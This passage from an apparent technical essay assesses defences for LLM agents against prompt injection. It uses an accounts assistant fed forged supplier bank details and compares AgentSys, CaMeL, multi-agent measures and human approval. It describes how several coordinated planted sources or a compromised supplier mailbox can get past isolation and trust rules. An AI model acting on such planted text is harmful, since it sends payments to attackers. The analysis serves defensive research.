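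The accounts assistant needs to make payments, but the company can restrict the payment tool. The tool could accept only a supplier's name and look up the account number in a protected register. The three planted notices could not then supply the recipient.

Isolation keeps planted text out of the main model's conversation, where the model would otherwise reread it at every step. In *AGENTSYS*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this rereading on AgentDojo tasks with four rounds of tool calls. Attacks succeeded 61% of the time when the agent first read the planted text in round one, 15% in round two and 6% in round three. Some of this decline is expected, because a late instruction has fewer steps left to affect.

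AgentSys gives each tool call to a temporary worker with a separate context. The worker returns only values in a fixed format, so the original text never enters the main agent's context. This isolation alone lowered the attack success rate to 2.2%. With further checks on the workers' actions, the rate was 0.8% on AgentDojo and 4.3% on another benchmark, ASB. The agent completed 64.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 63.5% without the defence, possibly because a shorter context made it easier for the model to find the relevant information.

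This is a much better trade-off than CaMeL or FIDES achieved, but it protects against a narrower problem. A false account number has the right format, so three workers could each read one notice and return the same number. The main agent would then see three matching results without the wording that might have made it suspicious.

### Four measures in a six-agent system

Some companies will combine several of these defences. Paul and Nandy reported in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (September 2026) that four measures together cut injection success from 31.2% to 4.2%. They tested a system of six agents that analysed financial documents, using 14 kinds of attack with 50 texts for each. They counted an attack as successful if an agent did something outside its permitted role.

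| Defence | Through the user's input | Through tool outputs | Between agents | Through the coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages between agents | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Filtering of messages | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Detection of unusual communication | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
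| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

The tool-output column is the most relevant to planted web pages, emails and documents. Most of the improvement there came from filtering, which partly relies on a classifier that looks for instructions. Limiting tools by role helped a little, and signatures didn't help. The headline result is therefore weak evidence for defences that work without judging content. The attacks also contained instructions rather than false claims.

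The large effect of signatures on messages between agents is also hard to explain, because an agent that has already been deceived by planted text would sign its own misleading message. The accompanying record of who contributed to each message may have caused much of the effect.

Paul and Nandy refined the attack texts to get past the instructions in the prompts, but not the four measures. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024, and the initial rate given for each kind of attack is the highest among the three models. The 4.2% reported for the combined defences doesn't quite fit the table. Weighting the four columns by their numbers of attacks closely reproduces the 31.2%, but gives about 3.2% instead of 4.2%, though the reduction is large either way.

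The paper doesn't report how many ordinary tasks the protected system completed. The filter's classifier had a false alarm rate of 2.3%. If that rate applies to each message and the errors are independent, about 30% of 15-message jobs would have at least one false alarm.

### What the restrictions cost

Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task completion vary widely. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered completion by a further 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for those two models. *SecureClaw* (2026), which introduces a rival system, reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in its AgentDojo test but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the rival system completed 59. This comparison may understate CaMeL's performance,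 because adapting a competitor's software for a test can put that software at a disadvantage.

When the attacks changed, CaMeL's security was affected less than its usefulness. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested it on 40 newly generated cases. With GPT-4o mini, CaMeL cut attack success from 45% to 5% (two cases), but the agent completed 32.5% of the user's tasks under attack, compared with 70% without CaMeL.

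Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined happened because the planner had to fix its plan before seeing any results. If a tool's output showed that another step was needed, the agent couldn't add it. Sometimes a specialist couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned a close match instead, and the plan continued unchanged.

Someone also has to write the labels and rules. Costa and colleagues wrapped each tool in code that labels the data it returns. CaMeL needs an exact description of each tool's output, because the planner writes its program without seeing any of that output. *SPA* (2026), which extends information flow control to agents that keep working across many requests, notes that CaMeL's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules for individual tools. For example, a company might label all authenticated mail from its suppliers as trusted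 so that fewer payments are blocked. An intruder with access to a supplier's mailbox would then get past the rule.

Later systems try to recover some of the lost work. To keep one untrusted document from blocking every later step, *APPA* (2026) lets the agent read the document in a disposable copy of the conversation, which returns only a restricted result. CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before any tool runs and tells the planner which path would break a rule, so that it can write a better plan. One of its sample rules requires a confirmation step before a security agent disconnects a computer. A similar rule could require the accounts assistant to plan a call to the supplier before any payment to a changed account.

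Some tasks are difficult to protect because their purpose is to act on outside information. About 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks require the agent to choose its actions after seeing the data. Many involve reading a file and doing what it says, and Costa and colleagues intend these to be blocked. The accounts assistant has the same problem even when no supplier has changed banks. Every invoice comes from outside, so a rule against untrusted recipients and amounts would block every payment. The company would need trusted records for both, such as its supplier register for the account and its purchase order for the amount.

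### Asking a person

A person can release a payment that a rule has blocked. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent security, proposes dividing actions into three groups by comparing the trust in an agent's beliefs and plans with the risk of the action. The agent acts alone if trust far exceeds risk, asks the user if the margin is small, and refuses if risk is greater. If trust rises whenever more sources agree, a coordinated attacker can plant enough sources to make the agent send a payment it would otherwise have asked the user about.

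The person also needs better evidence than the agent had. Suppose a finance manager reads the same three notices and knows nothing else about the supplier. If the notices are convincing, the manager will tend to approve them whether they are true or false. In the earlier example with a 10% chance of planting, three agreeing sources justified a confidence of 0.77, and the manager's approval would not change that figure. A manager could do better by reading more carefully and noticing a clumsy forgery, or by using new information, such as remembering that the supplier recently complained about a stolen password.

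Calling the supplier on a number the company already had provides new information. If such calls give the right answer 99% of the time, a confirmation would raise the confidence from 0.77 to about 0.997, and a denial would lower it to about 0.03. Replying to the email or calling a number printed on the PDF wouldn't provide this protection, because the attacker may answer.

The approval request should therefore show the old and new account numbers and the source of the new one, and include the supplier's contact details from the protected register. A summary written by the agent is not enough, because the agent may have accepted a forged record as genuine, as in Choi and colleagues' tests.

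Frequent approval requests make people careless. Costa and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, and *APPA* makes the same objection to mandatory approvals. Suppose a company pays 1,000 invoices a month and five have new bank details. Asking a manager to approve every payment would hide those five among 995 routine requests. Asking only when an account differs from the register would require five phone calls.
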